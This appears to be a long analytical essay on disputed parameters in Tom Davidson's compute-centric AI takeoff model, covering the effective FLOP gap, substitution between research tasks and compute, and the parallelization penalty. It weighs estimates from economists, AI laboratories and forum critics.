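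When the gap widens, the 20% mark stays in place, but everything below it becomes easier to automate. The 5% mark always equals the 20% mark divided by *unit*^2.5. When the gap is 1e4, *unit* is about 3.7 and the divisor is about 27. When the gap is 1e7, *unit* is 10 and the divisor is about 316. New information about the hardest tasks that widens the gap from 1e4 to 1e7 therefore lowers the 5% mark, which covers the easiest tasks, by a factor of about 12.

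This changes the forecast because wake-up comes at 6% of tasks. By interpolation, the compute needed for 6% falls about tenfold, from roughly 10^30.7 to 10^29.7 FLOP. The critic found that wake-up then comes about 2.4 years earlier, even though AGI becomes a thousand times harder to train. That is about what one would expect in the original model, where effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year and so takes two and a half years to grow tenfold. At the twelvefold annual growth in the later update, a tenfold increase would take about 11 months, so the flaw now matters less for the date of wake-up.

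Wake-up can come earlier even when the 20% mark becomes harder to reach. Starting from Kokotajlo's settings, the critic raised the training requirement from 3e29 to 1e33 FLOP and the gap from 1e2 to 1e5. The 20% mark rose from 3e27 to 1e28 FLOP, yet wake-up still came earlier. Under the formulas, the compute needed for 6% of tasks fell to about a third of its previous level.

The critic's replacement curve sets each mark below 20% at a fixed fraction of the 20% mark; the 5% mark, for example, is always about 3.7% of the 20% mark. These fractions reproduce Davidson's curve at his best guesses, but they stay the same when the gap changes. Under the replacement curve, making the hardest tasks harder does not move wake-up, and takeoff in the example lasts 11 years instead of about 8.6.

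Some of that increase probably comes from a change to the 50% mark rather than from the early tasks. The critic made that mark a weighted average of the 20% and 100% marks, which puts it at about 0.5% of the AGI training requirement when the gap is wide. In the example, automating half of all tasks then takes about 50 times as much compute as under Davidson's curve, so AI helps researchers less through the middle of takeoff. The critic doesn't report how much each change contributes to the extra 2.4 years.

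The critic's other example concerns a narrow gap. Suppose that training on 1e32 FLOP is enough for 20% of tasks, and that some trick like chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step, then makes the rest possible. The gap is then close to 1, so *unit* is too, and every mark moves to about 1e32. In Davidson's version, AI can do almost nothing until just before it can do everything. Wake-up comes three years later than with his best guesses, AGI comes a little over a year earlier, and takeoff lasts just over nine months. With the critic's curve, the trick has no effect on the early tasks, so wake-up doesn't move and AGI comes 3.4 years earlier. Takeoff lasts only about 0.1 years longer than under Davidson's curve.

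Davidson replied that if tasks are more bunched after the 20% mark, they are probably more bunched before it too, other things being equal. The critic's curve doesn't reflect this, since widening the gap above 20% doesn't change the spread below it. The critic acknowledged this drawback but answered that the gap is a separate input precisely because the spread might differ at different stages.

Both points are reasonable, and which one applies depends on what a forecaster has learned. Someone choosing a gap for the first time, knowing only that tasks vary widely in difficulty, should probably assume that they vary widely everywhere. Davidson's curve suits that forecaster. It misleads someone who has just learned that surgery or diplomacy is harder for AI than expected, because that tells them nothing about how easily AI can sort invoices. The critic offers the replacement only to point out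 an assumption that users might miss, which is one of the bridging premises Davidson left unstated.

Davidson had already acknowledged a different fault in the curve. The code makes the range from about 1% to 20% of tasks half as wide as the range from 20% to 100%, measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs) of training compute. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, his best guess is that the first range is about as wide as the second, or wider. He chose the narrower range so that users could combine a low training requirement for AGI with a wide gap between 20% and 100%. If AGI needed 1e30 FLOP and both ranges were 4 OOMs wide, AI could do 1% of tasks after about 1e22 FLOP of training. Developers had long since passed that level, but AI revenues suggested that AI could not yet do 1% of the world's cognitive work. When the critic adjusted the replacement curve to match Davidson's stated view,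 AGI arrived a little over two years earlier in the model.

Davidson suspected that the results depended mostly on the size of the gap and less on the exact shape of the curve. For takeoff length, the critic's experiments roughly support him. Going from his best guesses to the harder scenario adds about 3.6 years under his own curve, and switching to the critic's curve adds another 2.4. When the gap is close to zero, the choice of curve barely affects takeoff length, but it shifts the arrival date by about two years.

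### What uneven abilities suggest about the gap

Davidson gives AI's uneven strengths as the key reason for his 40% chance of a takeoff of more than five years. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he lists features that make a task easier for AI, including plentiful training data, quick feedback, mistakes that do little harm, and answers that are easier to check than to produce. AI might be able to do tasks with these features long before it can do the others.

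The reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 make that last feature more important. Their training relies on answers that a computer can check, so it should help most with mathematics and programming, and less with work such as calming an angry client. If developers keep getting much of their progress this way, the distance between the easiest and hardest tasks may grow, which favours a gap wider than 4 OOMs.

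A weakness in AI can also disappear quickly, as it did on the ARC puzzles between 2023 and 2026. If effective compute grew twelvefold a year in that period, AI crossed most of the human range on those puzzles in about 3 OOMs. The reviewer's objection applies to this evidence because it comes from within one domain, and reasoning training may have helped more with these puzzles than it would with most jobs. Still, AI may need only a few more OOMs to do well on a task it does badly today.

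The lower training requirement in *Takeoff speeds update* makes a rough test possible. If effective compute in the largest run has grown twelvefold a year since PaLM's 3e24 FLOP in 2022, it would be about 6e28 in 2026. With a requirement of 1e32 and a gap of 4 OOMs, AI should be able to perform 20% of the cognitive tasks of 2020 at 1e28, a level already passed. With a gap of 2 OOMs, it would reach 20% at 1e30, a little over a year away. If AI can't yet readily perform a fifth of those tasks, then either the gap is narrower than 4 OOMs or the requirement is higher than 1e32, but the test can't show which. Someone would also have to judge each task that people are paid to do, which Davidson concedes would involve many arbitrary decisions.

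The effect on takeoff length also depends on which tasks AI is good at. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer asks whether AI will automate AI research early or late. There are several reasons to expect it early. Computers can often check whether code works, benchmarks make progress easy to measure, and the work involves little besides thinking and typing. AI companies also have more reason than anybody to remove the remaining obstacles. If AI is better at AI research than at most other tasks, the gap between partial and full automation may be wide, but the research needed to cross it may also speed up early. Each extra OOM would then add much less than a year to takeoff.

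## Dispute over tasks that AI cannot yet do

Even if AI writes all of a laboratory's code, research still has to wait for people to choose the experiments and for computers to run them. In the FTM, the substitution parameter ρ sets how much this waiting slows research. Davidson set it at −0.5 in 2023. Economists who study past automation use a much lower value, which would make early AI less useful to researchers. Davidson has since argued for a higher value where the scarce input is computing power.

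### The gain from partial automation

The CES formula determines the limits on the gain from automating a share x of research tasks. If people start with one unit of work on each task, output is 1. Once AI takes over its share, people can do 1/(1 − x) units on each remaining task. If AI does the same amount on each of its tasks, output is 1/(1 − x), whatever the value of ρ.

If AI work is unlimited, AI's tasks drop out of the CES formula, because a huge number raised to a negative power is almost zero. Only the human tasks remain:

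Y = [(1 − x) × (1/(1 − x))^ρ]^(1/ρ) = (1/(1 − x))^(1 − 1/ρ)

The table compares two values of ρ. Davidson used −0.5, which gives an exponent of 3, and the critic of the model's code used −1.25, which gives an exponent of 1.8.

| Share of tasks automated | Minimum gain | Maximum gain, ρ = −0.5 | Maximum gain, ρ = −1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.95 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 | 3.5 |
| 75% | 4 | 64 | 12 |
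| 95% | 20 | 8,000 | 220 |

The minimum holds only if AI's output per task keeps up with that of people, who now have more time for each of their tasks. If AI produced only as much as people used to on half of the tasks, output at ρ = −0.5 would rise by a factor of about 1.4, not 2. Davidson rules this case out by requiring AI to match people's output per task.

How close a laboratory gets to the maximum speedup depends on how much AI work it can run. If AI can do half of the tasks and ρ is −0.5, research goes 4.6 times as fast with ten times as much AI work as human work, and 6.6 times as fast with a hundred times as much. At ρ = −1.25, ten times as much AI work already makes research 3.3 times as fast, out of a possible 3.5, so running more copies would add little. Davidson expects developers to spend heavily on AI that speeds up research, which puts his forecast nearer the maximum.

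A low ρ therefore postpones most of AI's help until late in takeoff. Choosing −1.25 instead of −0.5 changes the maximum gain by less than a third at 20% automation, but about fivefold at 75%. Once AI can do every cognitive task, human tasks no longer hold research back, and this ρ stops mattering. Davidson ranks the research bottleneck sixth among the inputs that most affect takeoff length, below inputs such as the effective FLOP gap, the parallelization penalty and software returns. The ranking depends on how far he let each input vary, so somebody who considers much lower values of ρ plausible would rank the bottleneck higher.

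### Weak links in the wider economy

The evidence for −0.5 is thin, and Davidson calls it "weakly-relevant". He also guesses that unlimited AGI without more machinery would raise world output about sixfold and hardware research about a hundredfold. These guesses are no better supported, and they imply that chip designers depend on equipment much less than the rest of the economy does.

Charles Jones, one of the economists whose growth model the FTM adapts, expects tighter limits than Davidson does. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the tasks that hold back production "weak links". They measure how easily tasks substitute for one another with the elasticity σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). Davidson's ρ of −0.5 corresponds to a σ of two thirds, while their preferred σ of 0.3 corresponds to a ρ of about −2.3. If σ were also 0.3 for research tasks, unlimited AI work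 on half of them would speed up researchers by a factor of at most 2.7.

Evidence for 0.3 comes from a 2022 survey by Gechert and colleagues, which found that economists' estimates of how easily firms substitute machines for workers average about that value. Newer studies give between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such figures as upper limits, because a firm that buys more machines can also give them new tasks, which makes substitution look easier than it is with a fixed division of work.

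Their other evidence comes from computers. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Yet the share of American private business income that goes to owners of computing equipment rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3%. If abundant computing could easily make up for scarce human work, computing's share should have grown. A σ below 1 predicts a falling share, but the fall alone can't distinguish a σ of 0.3 from one of 0.7.

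The choice of σ makes a large difference. Jones and Tonetti suppose that AI does all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, with infinite productivity, while everybody else's output stays the same. World output then rises by 18% if σ is 0.3, rises by half if it is 0.5, and more than triples if it is 0.75. Davidson's guess for a similar event was a sixfold rise. Much of this gap comes from the inputs, since the same formula gives a fourfold rise with a σ of two thirds and half of the economy automated.

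They then simulate growth as machines take over more of the tasks in both production and research. If machines keep improving relative to workers at the rate seen across American business since 1950, growth speeds up for decades but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry did, and can eventually do every task, incomes become infinite around 2060. Actual incomes could not become infinite, but the result marks the point where feedback in the model makes growth accelerate without limit.

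Both simulations use a σ of 0.3. Their results differ because the share of automated tasks rises at different speeds, so a low σ alone doesn't rule out a runaway. In the FTM, this share rises with the size of the largest training run, which grows by orders of magnitude within a few years, far faster than anything in Jones and Tonetti's historical data. Their results are also sensitive to their estimates of the share of tasks automated each year, which they got by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. If the true rate was half the estimate, the lower bound on how much faster machines improved than workers across private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

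Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert matrices almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. In his account, growth speeds up only when AI has removed the vast majority of such weak links, so the large gains come later. Davidson accepts this mechanism but expects a shorter delay.

Researchers at Epoch AI doubt the importance of research for another reason. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that most of AI's economic value will come from doing ordinary work throughout the economy, and that research will never account for most of it. Even if they are right, the three-year estimate could still hold, because Davidson defines takeoff by what AI could do, and AI research can greatly speed up progress in AI's abilities while making up a small part of world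 output.

### Why estimates from factories may not transfer

The dispute over chips is usually about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without more hardware. Davidson defended the possibility in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The essay assumes that AI can already do all the thinking in AI research, so the only scarce input is computing power for experiments. In this setting, ρ describes how well more thinking makes up for fewer chips.

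The objection he answers came from Epoch AI researchers, who wrote that there was "no good estimate of this key parameter that we know about" for AI research. They instead used Oberfield and Raval's estimate for American manufacturing, a σ of about 0.7 between labour and capital. This corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which they thought low enough to stop an explosion before software became ten times as efficient.

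Davidson reconstructs the calculation by giving equal weights to thinking and chips. With unlimited thinking and a fixed stock of chips, progress can speed up by at most a factor of 2^(−1/ρ). The exponent is smaller than the one for human tasks because no chips are freed for use elsewhere. If ρ is −0.4, software research could never go more than about six times as fast as now, and it would then slow down as new ideas became harder to find.

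Economists' estimates of ρ run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which allow a maximum speed of between roughly 2 and 100 times the present one. The Forethought essay gives several reasons to distrust them as a guide to AI research:

- In the data, the ratio of labour to capital usually varies by a factor of about two. An intelligence explosion would change the ratio by several orders of magnitude.
- The studies count workers and ignore how clever or fast they are. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that replacing every researcher with one as good as the best would speed up progress sixfold.
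- Better algorithms make experiments cheaper. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on systems of a given ability.
- A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of testing an idea on a much smaller model, or of stopping a failing experiment early.

He also points out that most studies cover only a year or so, while studies of longer periods find weaker bottlenecks. Jones himself suggested in 2003 that a firm that suddenly has many more workers can't use them well with its existing machines, but over time it invents ways of working that suit the new mix of workers and machines. Thousands of fast AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

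The argument that substitution is easier over long periods is weaker for human tasks than for chips. According to Jones and Tonetti, substitution looks easier over long periods partly because firms automate more tasks. The FTM already raises the share of automated tasks as AI improves, so raising ρ for this reason would count the same improvement twice. For chips, the argument depends on whether researchers can replace experiments with thinking. Davidson gives the extreme example of AI systems working through a neural network's arithmetic by thought alone, and concedes that nobody could do this in practice.

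Davidson's strongest argument infers ρ, which measures how easily research labour can replace compute, from how fast AI progress could become with unlimited labour. After asking AI researchers what they could do with unlimited help, he finds a limit of less than ten times the present speed implausible, and is somewhat doubtful even of a thirtyfold limit. The researchers could run smaller experiments, design better ones and optimise every part of the system. He therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. A critic could reply that the limit is low, and Davidson acknowledges in his Forethought essay that this reply is workable. Intuitions about what trillions of perfect researchers could do are weak evidence, because nobody has observed such a workforce.

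A commenter on the essay made a better argument against the manufacturing figure. The commenter imagined a world with all of today's chips but only one AI researcher, who thinks ten times more slowly than an ordinary employee. An economist there who applied the same formula would conclude that no number of researchers, however brilliant, could speed up progress more than about sixfold. Real laboratories, with the same chips and many more people, presumably exceed that limit by a wide margin. The formula assumes that thinking and chips happen to be in balance today, though the ratio between them has changed by orders of magnitude.

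Davidson accepted this as a compelling objection to the simplest version of the formula and as further support for a ρ above −0.2. He thought it was weaker if the scarce input is experiments close in size to the largest training runs, because more efficient algorithms don't increase the number of those experiments. In reply to that version, he pointed out that training runs had grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips for ten years, so laboratories could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size, yet algorithms kept improving.

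Tom Davidson concludes in his Forethought essay that a shortage of chips probably won't limit progress in the early stages of an intelligence explosion. If ρ, which measures how easily thinking can substitute for compute, is −0.2, then additional thinking alone can raise the speed of progress to at most 32 times its present level. The difference between a ρ of −0.2 and 0 is small until AI provides about 100,000 times as much thinking as people do. Davidson gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute grows by at least five orders of magnitude within a year without more hardware.

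The 2023 model is more conservative than this essay in one respect, because in the model better algorithms do not allow more experiments. But the model's supply of chips keeps growing. A shortage of compute for experiments therefore casts less doubt on the three-year median than on Davidson's forecast of superintelligence within a year of AGI, when software would be improving much faster than factories could make chips.

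### Estimates from AI laboratories

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) replaced the manufacturing figure with an estimate from AI company data. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and compared the chips each company used per employee with the price of chips relative to salaries. A company that can easily swap researchers for chips will buy many more chips per researcher when chips become cheaper relative to salaries. The strength of this response gives an estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between chips and researchers.

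Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute, at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. If σ is above 1, enough AI researchers could make up for any shortage of chips. But when Whitfill and Wu measured research in near-frontier experiments, meaning research compute divided by the compute of the largest training runs, σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

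The data can't show which version is right. Companies do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that journalists had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at the same level for every company in every year. They warn that, as a result, the estimate for experiments "could be badly wrong". Their headcounts also mix researchers with other staff, and they estimated many of the salaries from job advertisements and similar sources.

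Whitfill and Wu report that the results held up in their other checks, but one of these matters more than they suggest. Calculating chip prices differently lowered the favourable σ from 2.58 to 0.89. That is only about one standard error below 1, but the theoretical implications differ sharply above and below 1. If σ is below 1, software progress can run away on fixed hardware only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve, which they think is implausible.

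In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team from the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed past algorithmic advances and ran small tests. They found that researchers needed a lot of compute to develop and validate the largest advances, and could not simply scale them up from small versions. If that is typical, extra thinking will achieve little unless compute also grows.

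A reader on the forum LessWrong disputed the history in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, arguing that researchers first developed all three of the largest advances on the team's list at tiny scale, and that only the refined versions in modern systems may have needed larger experiments. The reader also thought the team's own tests showed little, because the team tested whether multi-query attention, the only method it classed as dependent on compute, made models more accurate, when researchers had designed it to make them cheaper to run. Both accounts may be partly right, since researchers can develop an idea on a few chips and still need many to test it before they trust it in an expensive training run.

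A fixed supply of chips slows research even at ρ = 0, where there is no ceiling. If compute contributes two thirds of the research input, doubling the number of researchers on the same chips raises research by only 26%. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds that this share cuts the returns to research about threefold, to less than 1. When returns are below 1, each software improvement leads to a smaller one, so progress on fixed hardware gradually slows. The disagreement over whether ρ is −0.2 or 0 therefore matters less than it seems if compute contributes most of the research input.

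Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, departs from the many growth models that add up researchers as if enough weak ones could replace a strong one. On that assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks, as the FTM does, and gets the same ceiling from the tasks that AI can't do.

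With chips and human researchers fixed, a software explosion then needs AI to improve fast enough in two ways. It must take over more tasks, which raises the ceiling, and do more work per chip on the tasks it already has, which brings research closer to the ceiling. Tadepalli measures each as the number of doublings produced by a doubling of cumulative research, and both must exceed 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, with a σ of 0.61. Both exceed 1 in 49% of simulations, and efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of them.

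If this is right, the tasks that AI can't yet do are not the main obstacle, because AI is learning them quickly. But the estimate for taking over tasks depends on a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of task that AI can complete half of the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. That length has doubled every four to seven months. The tasks are mostly in software and research, and METR has to be able to set and score them. A weak link such as judging which research direction will produce results in a year is hard to test this way. Tadepalli also leaves out the compute for experiments, so the 49% does not account for that shortage.

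The table compares the main figures on one scale. The last column shows the maximum speedup in research or output if work on half of the inputs became unlimited and the other half stayed fixed.

| Source | What has to substitute for what | σ | ρ | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti | Some tasks for others, whole economy | 0.3 | −2.3 | 1.3 |
| Tadepalli | Some tasks for others, AI research | 0.61 | −0.64 | 3 |
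| Davidson, 2023 | Some tasks for others, FTM | 0.67 | −0.5 | 4 |
| Oberfield and Raval | Labour for capital, manufacturing | 0.7 | −0.4 | 5 to 6 |
| Forethought | Thinking for compute, AI research | 0.83 to 1 | −0.2 to 0 | 32 or more |
| Whitfill and Wu | Researchers for compute | 2.58 | 0.61 | No limit |
| Whitfill and Wu | Researchers for near-frontier experiments | About 0 | Minus infinity | 1 (none) |

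Davidson's 2023 value is near the middle of the figures for tasks. For experiments, the only estimates from AI companies are at opposite extremes, so they give no reason to prefer either his newer range or the old manufacturing figure.

### What the laboratories report

AI companies now have some direct experience of partial automation. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May. Yet its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. Both findings are the company's own.

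Under the formula, automating 80% of tasks should speed up research at least fivefold for any value of ρ, provided that AI keeps up with the people on the remaining tasks. The two reports would contradict this if 80% of the code meant 80% of the tasks. The obvious explanation for the smaller reported gain is that code is only part of research. If writing code made up 40% of the work and AI did 80% of that, AI would have automated 32% of the tasks. The gain would then be between 1.5 and 3.2 times at ρ = −0.5, or between 1.5 and 2 times at ρ = −1.25. A gain somewhat below 2 is consistent with either value of ρ.

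The true share may be lower still, because deciding what the code should do and checking it afterwards are separate tasks that people usually do, even when AI writes every line. AI may also write code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, which raises its share of the code without saving much time.

The absence of a doubling limits which combinations of ρ and the automated share are possible. If Anthropic can run as much AI as it likes, the share can be at most 21% at ρ = −0.5, 32% at −1.25 and 38% at the value that Jones and Tonetti use. If AI only just keeps pace with the people, the share could be close to 50% at any of these values. Someone who knew the share could work out ρ, but nobody has measured the share. A shortage of chips for experiments would also hold back progress, regardless of AI's effect on the rest of the work.

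The finding that AI has not doubled the speed of AI research is also consistent with Davidson's model, since he expected less than a doubling at the start of takeoff. It is therefore evidence against the view that AI would have transformed research by now, but it provides little evidence about whether takeoff will last three years or ten.

Each company publishes a different measure of how much AI speeds up its research, and Tadepalli doubts that these measures are the most useful for forecasting an explosion. In Tadepalli's simulations, better data on the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs combined. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

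To test the role of chips, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets, and Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials. A laboratory could give some teams twice the chips and others twice the AI help, then compare their progress. This would avoid the guesswork about salaries and research budgets, but it would measure ρ only near the present balance of thinking and chips, and takeoff would move far from that balance.

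## Dispute over how much additional researchers speed up research

Even if AI could do every task in AI research, a laboratory with a thousand times as many researchers would not progress a thousand times as fast. The FTM accounts for duplicated work and waiting with a parallelization penalty, λ. The program raises each year's hardware and software research effort to the power λ before adding it to the running total. Kannegieter thinks the evidence supports a λ of 0.2 or lower, at which ten times as many researchers do at most 1.6 times as much effective research, compared with about five times at Davidson's default of 0.7.

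### What the studies measured

Kannegieter took his evidence from the notes on λ at the model's website, which cite *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). In that paper, Tamay Besiroglu's estimates of λ for machine learning run from 0.02 to 0.13. Besiroglu mentions a value of about 0.2 only for contrast, taken from *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (2020), in which Sequeira and Neves combined many economists' estimates.

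The table shows what these values imply. The last column uses Davidson's example of 100 million AI researchers replacing 20,000 people, a 5,000-fold increase.

| λ | Where the value comes from | Effective research with 10 times the researchers | With 5,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | FTM default | 5 times | 390 times |
| 0.2 | Sequeira and Neves, average | 1.6 times | 5.5 times |
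| 0.13 | Besiroglu, highest | 1.35 times | 3 times |
| 0.1 | Kannegieter's test value | 1.26 times | 2.3 times |
| 0.02 | Besiroglu, lowest | 1.05 times | 1.2 times |

If λ is 0.1, a hundred million tireless researchers would do research only a little over twice as fast as the original 20,000. The choice of λ therefore greatly affects predictions of what happens when AI labour becomes plentiful.

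The 0.2 is an average over research in general, not an estimate for AI. Sequeira and Neves found that the underlying estimates vary widely and that journals seem to publish some results more readily than others. Estimates tend to be higher when economists measure research by labour, which is closer to the case of adding AI researchers, than when they measure it by spending. They tend to be lower when the sample contains only rich countries, where much AI research takes place. Because one pattern suggests a higher figure for AI research and the other a lower one, they give no clear reason to depart from the average.

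Besiroglu's estimates are for machine learning, but the lowest is hard to believe. At λ = 0.02, doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress by only 1.4%. Poor data could produce such a low figure, because studies that measure research effort badly usually underestimate its effect. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods in this field, gives a similar warning about economy-wide productivity. The statistical evidence that measured research has a substantial effect on that productivity is "remarkably weak", so any estimate of diminishing returns from the same data is unreliable.

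A study's exponent may also describe something narrower than the FTM's λ. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), which Besiroglu co-wrote, treats computing equipment and scientists as separate inputs. In such an equation, the exponent on scientists reflects both crowding and the share of research that depends on people. The FTM applies λ to the combined output of people, AI and computers. If people account for half of that output, an exponent of 0.13 on scientists corresponds to a λ of 0.26. This correction roughly doubles the estimates but leaves them far below 0.7.

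Kannegieter has shown that the model's default is much higher than the published estimates, and Davidson accepted that Kannegieter might be right. The published estimates also have serious problems, and all of them are for human researchers.

### How much later AGI would arrive

Kannegieter lowered λ from 0.7 to 0.1 on the model's website and left everything else at Davidson's best guesses. Full automation moved from 2040 to 2045. (The 2040 date comes from a single run, so it differs from the 2043 median of the random runs.)

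Kokotajlo replied that the same change adds two years with the website's aggressive settings and three with his own. He recommended saying that a heavier penalty adds "a few years". Kannegieter agreed to clarify that his five years applied to the best-guess settings, but defended using those settings to isolate one input. The aggressive settings already give full automation in 2027, so any delay has less time to build up. With the conservative settings, the shift was larger than five years. Kokotajlo said he had not realised how sensitive the model was to λ.

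These figures all concern the arrival date. A heavier penalty also affects takeoff length, because it discounts AI labour most late in takeoff, when there is most of it. But the penalty applies to human researchers too, so some of the five years may fall before AI reaches the 20% mark and leave takeoff length unchanged. Kannegieter's dates do not show how many of the five years fall before that mark.

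### Whether AI researchers get in each other's way

Some of the loss that economists measure may come from rising salaries, which would not apply to AI. If a tenfold increase in spending on a field doubles salaries, it pays for only five times as many researchers. An economist who compared spending with results would then estimate a λ of 0.7 even if nobody had repeated anyone else's work. Davidson says he often chose the FTM's investment growth rates by asking how fast the number of researchers could grow. Those rates therefore already exclude salary increases, so λ should not account for them.

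He also expects the average researcher to become less able as a field grows, because it has to recruit less talented people. Copies of an AI system are all equally good, so AI labour avoids this part of the penalty. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) measures effort by counting people in occupations relevant to AI research. This avoids the salary problem but counts a beginner and a leading scientist as equal, which makes the effect of falling ability hard to separate from crowding. The paper also mentions a simpler view in which each scientist makes discoveries at a constant rate, which amounts to λ = 1, or no crowding.

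Helm-Burger added that AI systems can share what they know almost instantly and without error, citing interviews with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. A large group of such systems might therefore work more like one giant researcher than like a crowd of separate people. Kannegieter accepted that this could make communication within a team more efficient, but replied that rival firms such as Microsoft and Google, or Apple and Huawei, would not merge their AI workforces and would go on solving the same problems separately. He made the same argument about the United States and China, whose military research is largely separate.

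Kannegieter is right that rivals duplicate work, but this lowers λ only if the wasted share of effort grows as the field grows. If five firms with a thousand researchers each all do the same work, together they achieve what one thousand researchers could. If every firm doubles its staff, they achieve what two thousand could. Doubling the total number of researchers has doubled progress, even though four fifths of the effort is wasted both before and after the expansion. The wasted share could grow if most of the new AI labour goes to new competitors. If a few existing laboratories run most of the extra copies, past rates of progress already reflect the waste, and there is little reason to subtract it again.

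Kannegieter gave one reason to expect the waste to grow. He thinks hype attracts investors who cannot judge the technology, as it did in the dot-com and cryptocurrency booms, and that they fund projects with no chance of success. Kokotajlo answered that ignorant investors and secretive rivals are normal in most industries, and that Kannegieter needed to show that AI was worse. Kannegieter agreed that a comparison would strengthen his argument. Kokotajlo conceded that AI around the time of AGI might attract more hype than anything ever has, but doubted that this would change the forecast much.

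Kokotajlo also questioned whether λ should apply to AI assistance at all. If AI takes over the coding, which is half of the research cycle, the same researchers work twice as fast, with no new people to get in the way. Yet the FTM raises the whole research output to the power λ, as if the number of researchers had doubled. The doubling then counts as a gain of 1.6 times with λ at 0.7, but only 1.07 times with λ at 0.1. It is implausible that making every researcher twice as fast would help so little, which suggests that Kannegieter's value is too low for much of what AI does in the model. Helm-Burger raised a similar case, in which every existing researcher gets a very capable assistant. Kannegieter replied that assistants might speed up progress without changing the penalty, since firms would still chase the same goals. In saying this, he concedes most of the objection, because the penalty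 in the FTM reduces the speed-up itself.

### Running fewer copies faster

A developer with a fixed amount of computing power can often choose between running many copies of an AI system and running fewer copies that think faster. Running more copies causes crowding, which faster thinking avoids. Davidson therefore argued that a heavy penalty for crowding makes fast copies much more valuable, and he believed this penalty would increase the boost to research around the time of AGI.

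Davidson's model with Tom Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), separates the effect of researchers' thinking speed from the effect of their number. A company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Thinking and computing power for experiments contribute equally to research. The 30-fold increase in speed makes software progress 5.5 times as fast, whatever the value of λ. The 30-fold increase in numbers multiplies this by 2.8 if λ is 0.6, for a total of about 15, but by only 1.2 if λ is 0.1, for a total of about 6.5. Lowering λ from Davidson's 0.6 to Kannegieter's 0.1 therefore cuts the boost by more than half, but most of what remains comes from speed.

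In these figures, the total falls as λ falls, so they do not yet support Davidson's claim that a heavier penalty *increases* the boost. Whether he is right depends on what else in the model changes with λ.

### Changing λ without changing the returns

Davidson estimated software returns from the past, when people did all of the research. The FTM discounts each year's research by λ, adds it to the total, and then applies the returns, *r*, to that total. If research effort has grown steadily at a rate *g*, the discounted total grows at λ × *g*, and software grows at:

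growth of software = r × λ × g

The FTM assumes that human labour in software research was growing by about 20% a year before wake-up. With *r* at 1.25 and λ at 0.7, software efficiency would grow by 17.5% a year and double in about four years. Lowering λ to 0.1 without changing *r* would reduce growth to 2.5% a year and increase the doubling time to 28 years. Researchers have doubled the efficiency of algorithms about once a year, so a model with those settings cannot explain the progress they have already made.

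If λ is 0.1, *r* must rise to 8.75 to keep their product the same, since that product has to match the historical record. Some of Kannegieter's five years may therefore come from a penalty that slows ordinary human research below its known speed.

The economics literature also suggests that the two quantities should be considered together. In an earlier study, Sequeira and Neves found that existing knowledge strongly helps researchers make new discoveries, although not enough to sustain exponential growth with constant effort. The exponent φ in the FTM's equation measures this effect, and since *r* equals 1/(1 − φ), a high φ means high returns. Kannegieter used Sequeira and Neves's low λ but kept the FTM's φ of only 0.2.

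In Forethought's model, Davidson and Houlden treat the ratio of software growth to research growth as their best evidence and draw λ separately. If a run draws a λ with a heavier penalty for adding researchers, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises more slowly in that run, which keeps the ratio the same. They describe this choice as tentative, but it is easier to defend than changing λ alone.

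Refitting also explains Davidson's claim about fast copies. Suppose AI makes every researcher 30 times as fast for a year, the number of researchers stays constant, and experiments never delay them. The table gives the software improvement over that year under the FTM's equation, without applying the penalty to the speed-up.

| λ | Software returns, r | Improvement after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.25 | 8 times |
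| 0.1 | 1.25 (unchanged) | 1.8 times |
| 0.1 | 8.75 (refitted) | 60 times |

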